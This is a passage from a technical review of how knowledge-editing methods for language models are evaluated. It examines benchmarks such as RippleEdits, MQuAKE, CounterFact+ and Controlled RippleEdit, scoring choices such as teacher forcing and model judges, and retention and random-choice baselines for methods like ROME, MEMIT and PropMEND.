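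If so, an unedited score of 9.2 doesn't mean that the model got 9.2% of the questions right. A wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong profession, could have earned part of a mark. That would help explain why the unedited model scored more than twice as high with the judge as by exact match on non-verbatim questions:

| Method | Non-verbatim, judge | Non-verbatim, exact match |
|---|---|---|
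| Unedited | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| In-context baseline | 22.4 | 12.4 |
| Continued training, all layers | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| MEMIT | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| PropMEND | 22.4 | 17.3 |

Continued training did not help with these questions by either measure. The in-context baseline tied with PropMEND in the judge's scoring but fell five points behind it in exact match. PropMEND's training on RippleEdits answers may have taught the model to word its answers as the benchmark does, which would raise only its exact-match score. If so, the tie is the fairer result. The reversal between continued training and the in-context baseline also appears in exact match, with pooled scores of 42.6 and 23.4.

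Searching only the response still produces errors. Pohl and colleagues describe a prompt about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. The response began with "the Italian Parliament", but the search accepted "Rome", which appeared three sentences later in a statement that he was born there. In another case, the search rejected the correct first answer, "Lithium", because of its capital letter, and the response passed only when the word appeared again in lower case. Such false matches were more common in responses longer than about 30 tokens.

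To see which scoring method was more reliable, Pohl and colleagues had people check 200 examples. These are the shares of verdicts that agreed with the human ones, for responses of 24 tokens:

| Dataset | Exact match | Qwen2.5-32B as judge | Mistral-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 88.2% | 90.3% | 62.5% |
| CounterFact | 91.7% | 95.5% | 64.7% |
| MQuAKE | 89.7% | 89.7% | 65.4% |
| RippleEdits | 89.6% | 90.3% | 75.7% |

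The larger judge was slightly better than exact match and the smaller one much worse, so replacing exact match with a model doesn't necessarily improve grading. The sample is small, and in three-quarters of its cases an accepted answer first appeared late in some editor's response. Exact match would probably do better on ordinary cases. GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the judges, so its reliability on RippleEdits is still unknown.

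### Teacher forcing

Some tests use teacher forcing, in which the experimenter feeds the edited model the question together with the correct answer and checks at each position whether the model predicts the next token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as a single pass that gives all the answer tokens at once. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and each new token depends on the tokens it has already produced.

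For a question $q$ and a correct answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual teacher-forced score is

$$\text{TF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\Big[\,y_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid q, y_{<j})\,\Big].$$

Free generation replaces the correct earlier tokens with the model's own:

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid q, \hat{y}_{<j}), \qquad \text{Free} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big[\,\hat{y}_j = y_j\,\big].$$

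Suppose the right answer is "member of parliament", with each word as one token, and the edited model would say "singer". In free generation it scores 0. Under teacher forcing it gets the first word wrong, but the test then supplies "member" and then "member of", which make "of" and "parliament" easy to guess. The model scores two out of three without having used the edit.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure because a wrong token then stays in the context for later steps. The formulas also show that partial credit inflates the teacher-forced score. If the model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing, it will generate the same answer freely, as long as it always picks the most probable token. The two scores can therefore differ only when at least one token is wrong. A test that requires every token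 to be right gives the same result under both methods for an answer of fixed length.

Even an unedited model gets some credit for the new answers, and how much depends on the scoring method. Pohl and colleagues scored unedited GPT-J on MQuAKE against the new answers, which are mostly counterfactual. It got 20.4% with token-by-token scoring and 5.0% when they searched its generated text for the answers. With MEMIT's edits, the scores were 21.1% and 15.3%. The edits therefore seem to have done almost nothing by the first measure but to have tripled the number of right answers by the second.

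Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of teacher forcing in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used it to correct models' mistakes. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but under more realistic conditions six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat.

They then changed one part of the scoring at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. The table shows the average over five editing methods, calculated from their results. "Plain" means the question alone, and "with instructions" means the question preceded by task instructions.

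| How the test scored the answer | Plain | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 97.1% | 80.5% |
| Free generation, share of matching tokens | 93.1% | 61.3% |
| Free generation, model judge, text cut at the length of the correct answer | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| Free generation, model judge, model stops by itself | 29.8% | 34.4% |

The paper names teacher forcing as a key reason for inflated results, but with plain questions it accounted for only four points. Cutting the text at the right length had a much larger effect. When the models could continue, they often repeated the answer or added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model correctly answered "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Teacher forcing hides this problem too, because it fixes the length of the answer.

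When instructions came before the question, removing teacher forcing lowered scores by 19 points. The edits had been made with the plain question, so the models assigned the answer a lower probability and were more likely to make an early mistake. Propagation questions differ even more from the wording of the edit, so teacher forcing may distort their scores at least as much. Yang and colleagues tested only direct questions and paraphrases, so their experiments can't confirm this.

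A model that gives the right name and then repeats it has learned the fact but doesn't stop there, which is a different problem from never giving the name. If a judge fails both models, their scores don't show the difference. Before editing their model, Liu and colleagues trained it to give short answers, which reduced the repetition. Without that training, extra text gives a model more chances to pass a string search but also more chances to be failed by a judge.

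### Whether MQuAKE has the same problem

Liu and colleagues also considered using a multi-hop dataset, and they report a verbatim rate of 100% in MQuAKE-Remastered, the repaired version of MQuAKE. If this were true of the whole dataset, MQuAKE would be useless for testing whether a model can combine an edit with what it already knows.

The way the dataset is built doesn't support such a high figure. If an edit changes the last fact in the chain, the final answer is the edit's new object, so it appears verbatim in the edit. If edits change only earlier facts, the final answer comes from a fact that no edit mentions. The leading example in *MQuAKE* is of this second kind. After an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, the model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister.

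Zhong and colleagues describe one case of each kind. In both, the question is who created the official language of Helsinki.

| Question | Edit | New answer | In the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the official language of the city where Matti Vanhanen worked? | Helsinki's official language is Black Speech | J. R. R. Tolkien | No |
| Who created the official language of the city where Housemarque has its headquarters? | William Shakespeare created Finnish | William Shakespeare | Yes |

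The dataset's statistics allow a rough estimate of how common each kind of answer is. In 1,065 of the 3,000 sampled cases (36%), every fact is changed, including the last, so the answer always appears verbatim in an edit. The repaired version of the sample has the same counts. In the set of 6,334 cases for methods that edit weights, the share is 58%. In the remaining cases, the answer may or may not be copyable.

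*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* includes 240 two-hop questions with a single edit to the first hop and 359 with a single edit to the second. These are probably all the cases of this kind in a revised sample that the original MQuAKE team released, since that sample also has 599. The 240 first-hop cases, about 40% of the total, should have answers that aren't in the edit.

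Liu and colleagues may have arrived at 100% because they counted every fact in a chain as injected text, including the unedited ones. The last fact always contains the answer, so every case would then be verbatim. They report a similar problem in MuSiQue, a reading dataset whose passages together contain every fact a question needs. They may also have looked at only some of the cases, since they describe this as a preliminary study.

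MQuAKE can therefore still be used to test propagation if researchers separately score the cases whose last fact was edited. In the other cases, the model can't copy the final answer from an edit and needs at least one fact from its earlier training. A low score on the cases with an edited last fact would still be useful, because it would show that edits fail even when the model only has to repeat the new object. ROME scored only 7.6% on MQuAKE, although more than a third of the sampled cases had their answer in an edit, so its edits often failed in this way.

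## Questions whose answers should stay the same

An edit can propagate correctly and still do harm if it also changes unrelated answers. Researchers check for this with specificity questions. The four main kinds can each detect a different sort of damage.

| Kind of question | Example | Right answer before and after | Damage it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar subject, same relation | After an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, which city is Notre-Dame in? | Paris | The new object spreads to other subjects |
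| Same subject, other relation | After the same edit, in what year did the Louvre open as a museum? | 1793 | The edit disturbs other facts about the subject |
| Same subject and relation, other object | After Prince gains a sibling, who is another of his siblings? | Tyka Nelson | The new object replaces the old ones instead of joining them |
| Distant fact | What is the currency of Japan? | The yen | The edit damages the model in general |

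CounterFact includes questions about other subjects whose correct answer is the same as the edited subject's old answer. In an example from Meng and colleagues, an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After MEND made this edit, the model also gave medicine as the physicist Robert Millikan's field.

RippleEdits covers the second and third kinds with its relation specificity and preservation questions. Zhang and colleagues showed that the second kind matters most for ROME. Testing distant facts rarely reveals the damage from a single edit, as with zsRE, but it can show when many edits have ruined a model, as with ROME on MQuAKE.

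### Putting the edit in the prompt

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so they can miss damage that appears only when a prompt mentions it. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, call this problem "loud facts". They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

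Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt. If an edit makes English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the test prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". These are the shares of prompts passed, in per cent:

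| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read. A fair test therefore compares each edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts. On GPT-J, ROME scores 4 points below the unedited model on CounterFact and 30 points below it on CounterFact+. For MEMIT, the gap grows from 1 point to 23.

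Constrained fine-tuning scores best on CounterFact+, but it also makes weaker edits, and an edit that doesn't carry over to a paraphrase is less likely to change answers that should stay the same. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, it passed only 47.9% of paraphrase prompts on GPT-J, compared with 99.1% for ROME.

CounterFact+ prompts contain both the edited subject and the new object, so they can't separate two possible reasons why an edit changes answers that should stay the same. The subject's name may trigger the new object, or the edit may make the model more likely to repeat an object it has just read. Prompts that mentioned only the subject would isolate the first cause.

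Comparing "French" with "English" also misses changes to other words. The Louvre edit, for example, made "Vatican" more likely too. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore use the KL divergence between the probabilities of the next word $w$ before the edit, $P$, and after it, $P^*$:

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

On GPT-J, moving from CounterFact to CounterFact+ multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. The published values are too small to fit the formula. ROME's value on CounterFact+ is 0.000018, which would limit the average change in the gap between the probabilities of the right object and the new one to less than one percentage point, but the same paper reports a change of 23 points. The code probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 words and word pieces in the vocabulary instead of summing, which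 wouldn't affect comparisons between methods.

### Specificity scores on RippleEdits

Liu and colleagues' re-scoring of RippleEdits also covers 2,264 specificity questions. The scores below come from the same model judge and small Llama model as their efficacy scores.

| Method | Verbatim | Non-verbatim | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.2 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 10.4 |
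| In-context baseline | 18.8 | 28.7 | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Continued training, all layers | 15.8 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 3.3 |
| Continued training, three layers | 20.7 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT | 22.0 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 7.3 |
| MEND | 24.3 | 23.6 | 25.8 | 8.4 |
| PropMEND | 24.1 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 27.3 |

The last two columns divide the same questions by type. The verbatim column is less useful than the non-verbatim one. Every method beat the unedited model on it, which is odd for answers that shouldn't change, but repeating part of the injected fact can earn credit on these questions. (The group's size is also unclear. The results list 165 verbatim questions, while the paper's verbatim rates imply 294.)

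Four steps of continued training on a single sentence, with all layers updated, lowered the score on non-verbatim questions from 27.7 to 16.0. PropMEND raised the score to 35.4, which the paper presents as strong specificity.

But an edit that changed nothing would leave this score at 27.7, so any gain must come from questions the model got wrong, or only partly right, before the edit. This is easier to see in the exact-match results, which count right answers. The unedited model got about 487 of the 2,099 non-verbatim questions right and PropMEND got about 737, so at least 250 of PropMEND's right answers were new.

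These new answers probably came from PropMEND's training. The training split of RippleEdits contains 12,223 relation specificity questions, from which PropMEND could learn what typical answers look like. The new answers may be useful, but they don't show that the edits left other facts intact. The total would be the same if PropMEND had kept all 487 old answers and added 250, or kept 244 and added 493.

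### Measuring retention

To find out what an edit destroyed, a test should look only at questions the model answered correctly beforehand. With $f$ for the original model, $f^+$ for the edited one, and $a_j$ for the right answer to question $q_j$,

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{\big|\{\,j : f(q_j) = a_j \text{ and } f^+(q_j) = a_j\,\}\big|}{\big|\{\,j : f(q_j) = a_j\,\}\big|}.$$

An edit that changes nothing scores 100% on this measure, and no method can score higher by learning new answers. The measure also accounts for how much each model knew before the edit, whereas an ordinary accuracy of 25% might mean that a model lost most of its knowledge or that it never had much.

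The published totals give only an upper limit on retention. After continued training on all layers, about 363 non-verbatim answers were right by exact match, so the model kept at most 75% of its original 487 correct answers. It kept fewer if some of the 363 had been wrong before training. The upper limit for PropMEND is 100%, so the totals don't show whether it lost any correct answers. Liu and colleagues would need to compare the answers question by question to calculate the actual retention for either method.

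Scores that count only facts the model knew before the edit, like those of Cohen and colleagues, come closer to measuring whether it retains them. ROME scored 20.6% on relation specificity when editing facts about popular entities in LLaMA, which suggests that it disturbed most of the facts tested.

Retention can also miss leaks, because it leaves out questions the model answered wrongly before the edit. For example, GPT-2 XL wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer before the edit to Pierre Curie. If the edit changes this to a medical scientist, it has leaked, but retention doesn't count it. A test can catch such cases by also counting how often the edit's new object appears in answers where it doesn't belong.

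Another solution is to choose questions that the model almost always gets right, as Liu and colleagues did in a later dataset with single-hop control questions.

### Reading specificity beside efficacy

A perfect retention score is easy to get, since an edit that does nothing achieves it. Tests that score correct answers have the same weakness. In the CounterFact results of Meng and colleagues, no editing method matched the unedited model's neighbourhood score:

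| GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

The harmonic mean works well here because it gives nearly the same low score to the unedited model, which learned nothing, and the fine-tuned model, which gave the new object as its answer almost everywhere. But it doesn't measure whether the edit carries into related questions.

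An edit can leave the specificity score almost unchanged and still barely improve related answers, so specificity should be reported with a propagation score. Continued training on three layers, for example, did little damage on non-verbatim specificity questions, scoring 26.3 against the unedited model's 27.7. But it also did almost nothing to improve answers to non-verbatim efficacy questions, where the score rose only from 9.2 to 9.7.

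Some editing methods skip edits that they predict will go wrong. JNO, the method proposed by Huang and colleagues, skips 3.7% of the requested edits to Llama 3. This raises its relation specificity score from 66.5 to 72.4 and lowers its success on the edits themselves from 98.9 to 96.2. The 5.9-point gain is larger than the share of edits skipped, probably because the experimenters made the edits in sequence and the skipped ones would also have damaged answers related to other edits. Huang and colleagues count skipped edits in all their scores, so a method can't look better just by attempting the easy ones.

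### Predicting where the damage will fall

No test can check every fact in a model, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which facts an edit will disturb. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, use the gradient of an answer's probability, which shows how each weight would have to change to make the answer more likely. For an edited fact $x$ and another fact $y$, with questions $q$ and original answers $a$, their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

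$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

A small step that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely if the cosine is near 1, but hardly affects it if the cosine is near 0. Real edits with ROME and MEMIT aren't small steps along the gradient, so experiments are needed to test whether the cosine predicts their effects.

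Qin and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B. Gradient similarity correlated with propagation, with correlations as high as 0.85, for the four RippleEdits question types whose answers should reflect the edit. The data points formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between those groups.

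High gradient similarity doesn't mean that an answer will change correctly. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, so the edit affected both. When asked about his language, the models tended to answer "Syria", which had higher gradient similarity to the edit than the correct answer, "Arabic".

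Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with gradient similarity for relation specificity and preservation, the two types of question whose answers should stay the same. They take this as confirmation that the measure applies to facts that should change. It also means that gradient similarity did not predict damage in this test. One possible reason is that they measured whether the right answer became more or less likely. If the probabilities for similar facts changed a lot but in both directions, the rises and falls could cancel out.

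Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, measure the size of the change regardless of direction. Their method, CLaRE, runs the model on a prompt for each fact and records the hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally, at the last word piece of the subject's name. The hidden state comes from the last of the middle layers that earlier work linked to factual recall. The CLaRE score for two facts is the cosine similarity of their hidden states, and computing it doesn't use gradients.

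The researchers tested five editing methods on three models, using 1,000 pairs of facts per model, each with one fact to edit and one to watch. They compared the predictions of CLaRE and gradient similarity with the shift in the model's raw output scores and the change in the log-probability of the watched fact's original answer. CLaRE's rank correlation with these changes was 62.2% higher on average than that of gradient similarity. The average correlation was 0.83 for CLaRE and 0.53 for gradient similarity.

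Those figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of output shifts, but for most pairs, editing one fact barely affects the other. Correlations on randomly chosen pairs would probably be lower for both predictors. For Llama 3, the paper's main table also lists correlations of 0.80–0.88 between CLaRE and the output shift, while its layer-by-layer analysis lists 0.62–0.71 for what it describes as the same pairs. Even the lower range is above the 0.39–0.47 for gradient similarity.

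A large change in a watched fact isn't necessarily damage. The watched facts are those the experimenters didn't edit, and some may need to change after the edit. Output scores can also shift without changing the answer. CLaRE is therefore better for choosing which questions to ask than for scoring an edit.

Results from Baser and colleagues suggest that tests should ask about more than the edited subject. They linked facts whose similarity was above 0.7, the level at which changes began to rise sharply. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A benchmark limited to the edited subject would miss most of these links. Huang and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J disturbed more of the facts that should stay the same when those facts lay close together in the model's internal representations. Both results are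 correlations and don't show what causes the damage.

### Damage by distance

Most benchmarks treat a fact as either related to an edit or unrelated. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how damage varies with a fact's distance from the knowledge being removed. It studies unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model rather than add new facts. Its results therefore don't show how factual edits spread, but its design could be useful for testing that.

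The main dataset starts from 584 topics in a set of questions about biological weapons. For each topic, a search system ranks up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by how similar their text is to the topic, and a language model writes multiple-choice questions from them. This produced 352,961 questions. If $U(\theta, c')$ is the original model's accuracy on topic $c'$, $\theta'$ the model after unlearning, and $d(c, c')$ the distance from the target topic $c$, the damage at distance $x$ is

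$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\,c' :\, d(c,c') = x}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big].$$

The result is a curve instead of a single score. All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B did the most damage near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance from the target grew, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. ELM's curve was nearly the same on three other models, and the curve for another method, RMU, was nearly the same on the one other model it was tested on. The shape of the curve therefore seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

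The formula subtracts average accuracies, so newly correct answers can offset ones that became wrong, as they can in the RippleEdits scores. Text similarity is also an imperfect measure of how closely knowledge is related. The seven articles nearest to the one on Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, included those on blood oranges and the colour orange. In a check of the method, people shown one close and one distant topic picked the closer one 85–97% of the time. They answered only 71–76% of the questions correctly even when given the source facts, so some questions may be unclear.

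A version of this test for factual edits would also have to sort the questions by whether their answers should change, then draw a separate curve for each group. In unlearning, losing knowledge close to the target is often the aim. After a factual edit, some of the closest facts should change and others shouldn't. If the United Kingdom gets a new prime minister, the prime minister's party and the country's capital are both close to the edit, but only the party may need a new answer. A single curve would mix changes that should follow from the edit with damage to facts that should stay the same.

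## Controlled datasets in which the model already knows the other facts

A wrong answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence that an edit failed to propagate if the model may never have learned the second fact, as is often the case with the obscure entities in RippleEdits. Liu and colleagues therefore built Controlled RippleEdit, a dataset in which each edit is about an invented subject and the second fact is one the model can already state.

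### An invented subject and three known entities

Each edit is a short text that links an invented person or company to three well-known entities of the same type. In the paper's example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea, and lived in China after he retired. The questions come in pairs:

| Efficacy question | Specificity question | Answer to both |
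|---|---|---|
| What is the currency of the country where Adam Jacobson was born? | What is the currency of the United States? | US dollar |
| What is the capital of the country where he spent his adult life? | What is the capital of South Korea? | Seoul |
| What is the language of the country where he lived after retirement? | What is the language of China? | Chinese |

The efficacy question identifies the country only through Jacobson, so the country is the bridge entity. The injected text doesn't contain the answer. The specificity question names the country. If a model answers "Seoul" to the specificity question but not to the efficacy question, it had the second fact and failed to connect it to the edit.

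Jacobson doesn't exist, so the edit changes nothing about South Korea and the right answers are hard to dispute. But the model has no old belief about Jacobson for the edit to replace, so the dataset can't show whether a new fact displaces an old one, as it must when a country changes its prime minister.

The entities are countries, people, languages, events, organisations, species and creative works. Liu and colleagues wrote two templates for each type, one about a person and one about a company. A company might open in one country, expand to a second and put its headquarters in a third. Some of the links are much looser, as in the template where a person writes a school report about one historical figure, writes a college thesis about another, and later curates exhibitions about a third.

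The researchers started with 760 entities and 48 relations and removed those that a small model didn't know well. To find these, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on ten example questions for each relation, asked it about every valid pair of entity and relation, and used another model as a judge to compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. They kept pairs that scored above 0.4 out of 1, then dropped any entity type left with fewer than 20 entities or fewer than four relations. This left 189 entities and 38 relations. The threshold is lenient because some inaccurate answers get half marks on the judge's scale.

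The specificity scores provide a better check. For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which they first trained on 500 questions about the dataset's entities and relations to reinforce its existing knowledge. Before any edit, it scored 91.2 out of 100 on the specificity questions and 8.0 on the efficacy questions. The model already had nearly all of the second facts, so missing facts can't explain a low efficacy score after an edit unless the edit itself destroyed them.

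One version of MEND scored only 9.1 on efficacy, but its specificity score had dropped to 58.3, so the edits had damaged many of the second facts. Continued training on all layers was a much clearer failure to propagate, with scores of 12.0 on efficacy and 88.2 on specificity.

### How PropMEND learns from propagation questions

PropMEND learns from the same kind of question that the dataset asks, which matters for what its scores can show. It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output determines changes to another network's weights. Training repeats four steps:

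1. The language model reads the injected text $\mathbf{f}$ and assigns it a probability $p(\mathbf{f})$. The inner loss measures how improbable it finds that text: $L^{I} = -\log p(\mathbf{f})$. The gradient of this loss is the change that ordinary training would make.

2. The hypernetwork $g_\phi$ modifies the gradient. For a weight matrix $W$ and a single token, the gradient is the product $\delta u^{\top}$, where $u$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. The hypernetwork takes these two vectors and returns new ones, which determine the edit:

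$$(\tilde{u}, \tilde{\delta}) = g_\phi(u, \delta), \qquad \tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned step size. For a longer text, the products for all tokens are added together.

3. The edited model answers $n$ propagation questions about the text. The outer loss is low if the model gives the right answer $a_j$ to each question $q_j$ a high probability and its output on an unrelated input $z$ hardly changes. With $\tilde{p}$ for the edited model's probabilities, the loss is

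$$L^{O} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,\tilde{p}(\cdot \mid z)\big) - \frac{c_e}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \tilde{p}(a_j \mid q_j)$$

The constant $c_e$, usually 0.1, balances the two aims.

4. An optimiser adjusts the hypernetwork's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the outer loss. The language model returns to its original weights, and the process starts again with another text.

At test time, the hypernetwork receives only a new text. It has to produce an edit that will help with questions it isn't given, based on what helped during training.

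Liu and colleagues also tested a smaller version of PropMEND that edits five layers. When they replaced the propagation questions in its outer loss with paraphrases, as in MEND, efficacy fell from 56.7 to 10.6, hardly above the unedited baseline. Training the editor on paraphrases therefore barely improved propagation.

### Familiar and unseen material

The hypernetwork trained on 4,000 texts. The main test uses new invented subjects, but the real entities and relations are the ones from training. Three further test sets use entities that never appeared in training, relations that never appeared, or both. These are the efficacy scores on Qwen-2.5-1.5B:

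| Method | Familiar | Unseen entities | Unseen relations | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| In-context baseline | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Continued training, all layers | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

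PropMEND matches the in-context baseline on familiar material, as it did on the non-verbatim questions in RippleEdits, but falls behind once the material is new. When both entities and relations are unseen, PropMEND loses nearly three-quarters of its score, while the baseline keeps most of its score.

The scaled-up version used a hypernetwork of 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million, and 30,000 training texts instead of 4,000. It scored nearly perfectly on familiar material. It gained 7.5 points when only the entities were new, 9.6 points when only the relations were new, and 0.1 points when both were new.

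Results on the familiar questions may overstate how well the edited fact propagates. The paper's lists contain 687 combinations of a familiar entity with a familiar relation, such as Malaysia and its capital. If the training texts have as many questions as the test texts, the hypernetwork was trained on each combination about 27 times, or about 200 times in the scaled-up version. It could have learned to write "Kuala Lumpur" into the model whenever a text mentions Malaysia, so that the edited model wouldn't need to look up the second fact itself.

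The scores suggest that the hypernetwork supplied at least some of the second facts. The unedited model scored 91.2 on the specificity questions, and a model that relied on its own knowledge for the second fact should score no higher than that on the efficacy questions. The scaled-up PropMEND scored 98.5. Llama-3.2-1B shows the same pattern, with 94.7 on specificity before editing and 97.8 on efficacy afterwards.

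The smaller PropMEND scored higher when its outer loss used propagation questions instead of paraphrases. The gain was 46 points on familiar entities and relations, 21 on unseen entities, 16 on unseen relations, and 4 when both were unseen. Most of the benefit therefore depended on training with the same entities or relations.

Even these gaps may understate the problem, because some of the unseen material is close to the training material. For example, the training species include "panda" and the unseen species include "giant panda". One unseen relation is the name of a language's alphabet or script, while a training relation is the writing system the language uses. The dataset also has no test with new templates. In every text about a person and three countries, the person is born in the first, lives in the second and retires to the third, so the hypernetwork has been trained on the first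 hop in every test set.

The set in which both are unseen also has a different mix of questions. Each text gets one question for every unseen relation of its entity type, and only events have two such relations. The set has 350 texts and 447 questions, which implies that 97 texts are about events and that 194 questions are about when an event took place or ended. About 43% of the score therefore depends on the dates of nine events. The unedited model could recall these facts (it scored 91.1 on specificity), but some of the drop from 34.7 to 17.7 could still come from the change in questions.

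An experiment on much smaller models may explain the drop. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on artificial facts. The training data included every individual fact, but its two-hop questions used only some of them. The trained models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was among those used in two-hop training, even when the first was not. If the second fact was not among them, accuracy stayed near chance.

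PropMEND's familiar test also combines a new first fact with a practised second one. Zhang and colleagues explain their result by what the upper layers learn. When a model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. The upper layers therefore don't learn to look up a fact about a bridge entity unless the model is trained on two-hop questions. This explanation may not apply to PropMEND, which edits a language model that already has some ability to chain facts.

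### What random choice among the three entities would score

A score of 34.7 with unseen entities is well above the unedited 6.8, so the edit clearly had an effect. But each text mentions three entities of the same type, and a model could get about a third of the answers right without knowing which entity goes with which fact. For example, it might associate Jacobson with the United States, South Korea and China, and answer any question about his life with the currency or capital of one of them.

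Liu and colleagues don't calculate what this would score, but an estimate can be inferred from their results. Let $k$ be the specificity score, which approximates how often the edited model knows the property it needs, and $c$ the average credit for an answer about one of the other two entities. A model that picks at random gets

$$\text{Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}k + \tfrac{2}{3}c.$$

Always picking the first entity in the text would give about the same result, because each question is about one of the three entities, chosen at random. With $c = 0$, the score is a third of the specificity score. The table gives this $c = 0$ score in brackets after each efficacy score.

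| Model and method | Familiar | Unseen entities | Unseen relations | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, in-context | 63.1 (28.7) | 59.4 (29.0) | 58.6 (27.6) | 51.9 (27.2) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, PropMEND | 64.0 (31.2) | 34.7 (27.7) | 33.3 (28.3) | 17.7 (28.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, scaled up | 98.5 (32.0) | 42.2 (29.5) | 42.9 (29.1) | 17.8 (28.0) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PropMEND | 76.7 (31.8) | 35.2 (27.2) | 34.5 (28.0) | 18.3 (25.8) |
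| Llama-3.2-1B, scaled up | 97.8 (32.4) | 42.5 (29.1) | 41.8 (29.8) | 20.9 (29.3) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PropMEND | 69.9 (31.5) | 42.4 (29.9) | 34.0 (31.1) | 19.2 (29.9) |

On familiar material, PropMEND scores far above the random-choice baseline, so the edited models could usually tell the three entities apart. When only the entities or only the relations are unseen, it scores 3 to 14 points above that baseline.

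Random choice would score somewhat higher than the figure in brackets, because answers about the wrong entity sometimes earn credit. For example, three of the seven unseen countries use the euro, and half of the familiar languages use the Latin alphabet. The judge also seems to give part marks for wrong answers of the right kind. Random choice would match PropMEND's scores on Qwen if wrong picks earned an average of 10.5 marks out of 100 on unseen entities and 7.5 on unseen relations. The unedited model, which had no information about the invented subjects, earned 6.8 and 10.5 respectively.

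Random choice could therefore explain all or nearly all of those two scores. It is less likely to explain the scaled-up version's score, because a wrong pick would then have to score about 20.

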